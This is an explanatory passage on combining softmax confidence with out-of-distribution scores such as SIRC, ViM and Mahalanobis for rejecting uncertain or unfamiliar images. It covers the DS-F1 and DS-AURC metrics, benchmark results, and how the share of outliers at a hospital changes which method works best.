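Xia and Bouganis call their method Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). It combines a main score S₁, such as softmax confidence, with a feature score S₂ that tends to be lower for outliers:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b × (S₂ − a)))

S₁max is the highest possible value of S₁, which is 1 for softmax confidence. Xia and Bouganis set *a* to three standard deviations below the average of S₂ on familiar images, and *b* to 1 divided by that standard deviation.

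For an image with a softmax confidence of 0.90 and an average feature score, C is −0.105, almost the same as with softmax alone. If the feature score is five standard deviations below average, C is −0.84, about the same as for an ordinary image with a softmax confidence of 0.20. SIRC therefore leaves the ranking of ordinary images nearly unchanged and lowers the ranking of unfamiliar ones.

A very high softmax confidence can outweigh an unusual feature score. At a confidence of 0.9999, the same feature score gives a C of only −0.0008, so the safeguard would still accept the image before an ordinary one with a confidence of 0.99.

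Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on convolutional networks trained on 200 classes of everyday photographs. They used a feature score called the residual, which measures the part of an image's features that lies outside the main patterns in the training data. With a ResNet-50, adding the residual raised the average AUROC for separating correct predictions from outliers (0.910 to 0.926) and lowered the AUROC for separating them from errors by less than 0.002. When the outliers were colonoscopy frames, the residual alone was worse than guessing (0.381), but SIRC was almost as good as softmax (0.955 against 0.958).

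### Two thresholds and a joint test

A two-stage safeguard first checks whether the image resembles the training data, then whether the prediction is likely to be right. It accepts a case only if both scores reach their thresholds. Because the scores stay separate, the hospital can also see which check a rejected case failed. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommended combining scores this way after their experiments with rulers.

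*From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes two metrics for such designs. Both count an accepted answer as correct only if the image is familiar and the classifier is right.

- **DS-F1** ("DS" stands for double scoring) combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, with recall, the share of all familiar images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. It is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) at the best pair of thresholds.
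- **DS-AURC** finds the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds can reach at each level of coverage, counting coverage on familiar images only. It then averages those risks.

Adding a second score cannot make either metric worse, because the developer can always set its threshold loose enough to accept everything. So a small improvement is weak evidence that the second score is useful.

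The paper tested a transformer on ImageNet photographs with softmax as the error score. Adding the Mahalanobis score as an input check lowered the AURC × 1000 from 241 to 226 when the new classes resembled the familiar ones and from 98 to 77 when they did not. The F1 score at the best single operating point hardly changed, going from 0.7055 to 0.7056 in the first case and from 0.7905 to 0.7926 in the second. SIRC with the residual did slightly worse than plain softmax on this transformer (245 and 103) but better on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100.

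A hospital also has to choose its thresholds before it sees the outliers. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* simulated this by choosing thresholds on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 and testing them on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. The F1 score was 0.244 with softmax alone, 0.249 with an OOD score alone and 0.260 with both. The best thresholds for the digits would have raised the F1 score with both to 0.319, an increase about five times as large as the gain from adding softmax to the OOD score.

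None of these experiments trained a classifier on medical images, and the mixtures contained far more outliers than most clinics would expect. One outlier collection in the ImageNet test has 49,000 images, about as many as ImageNet's own test set.

### How the share of outliers changes the winner

Xia and Bouganis note that the AUROC for a mixture of errors and outliers is a weighted average of two AUROCs, one for separating errors from correct predictions and the other for separating outliers from correct predictions. Their published results can therefore be used to compare methods at any share of outliers. With the ResNet-50, ViM, an OOD detection method that adds the residual to the energy score, reached 0.806 for errors and 0.923 for outliers, while softmax reached 0.904 and 0.910. The classifier got 19% of familiar images wrong.

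| Outliers among all images | Softmax | ViM | SIRC with the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.904 | 0.806 | At least 0.902 |
| 10% | 0.906 | 0.849 | At least 0.911 |
| 50% | 0.909 | 0.905 | At least 0.922 |
| 90% | 0.910 | 0.921 | At least 0.925 |

ViM overtakes softmax only when outliers make up more than about 58% of all images. A benchmark with mostly new classes would therefore favor ViM, but softmax is the better choice of the two for a hospital where a few percent of images are outliers. SIRC overtakes softmax once outliers reach a much smaller share, at most about 2.4%.

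The crossing point also depends on the classifier's error rate and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the classifier misread only 1% of familiar images and the AUROCs stayed the same, ViM would overtake softmax at about 7% outliers, because there would be fewer ordinary errors to find. With the original error rate, a hospital that considered an accepted outlier ten times as harmful as an ordinary error should switch to ViM at about 12% outliers.

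A hospital can set those costs itself, but it has little control over the share of outliers and may not know what that share is. It could estimate how often staff send the wrong kind of image by checking a sample of recent files. The share of patients with a disease absent from the model's training data is harder to estimate, because someone has to diagnose those patients first.
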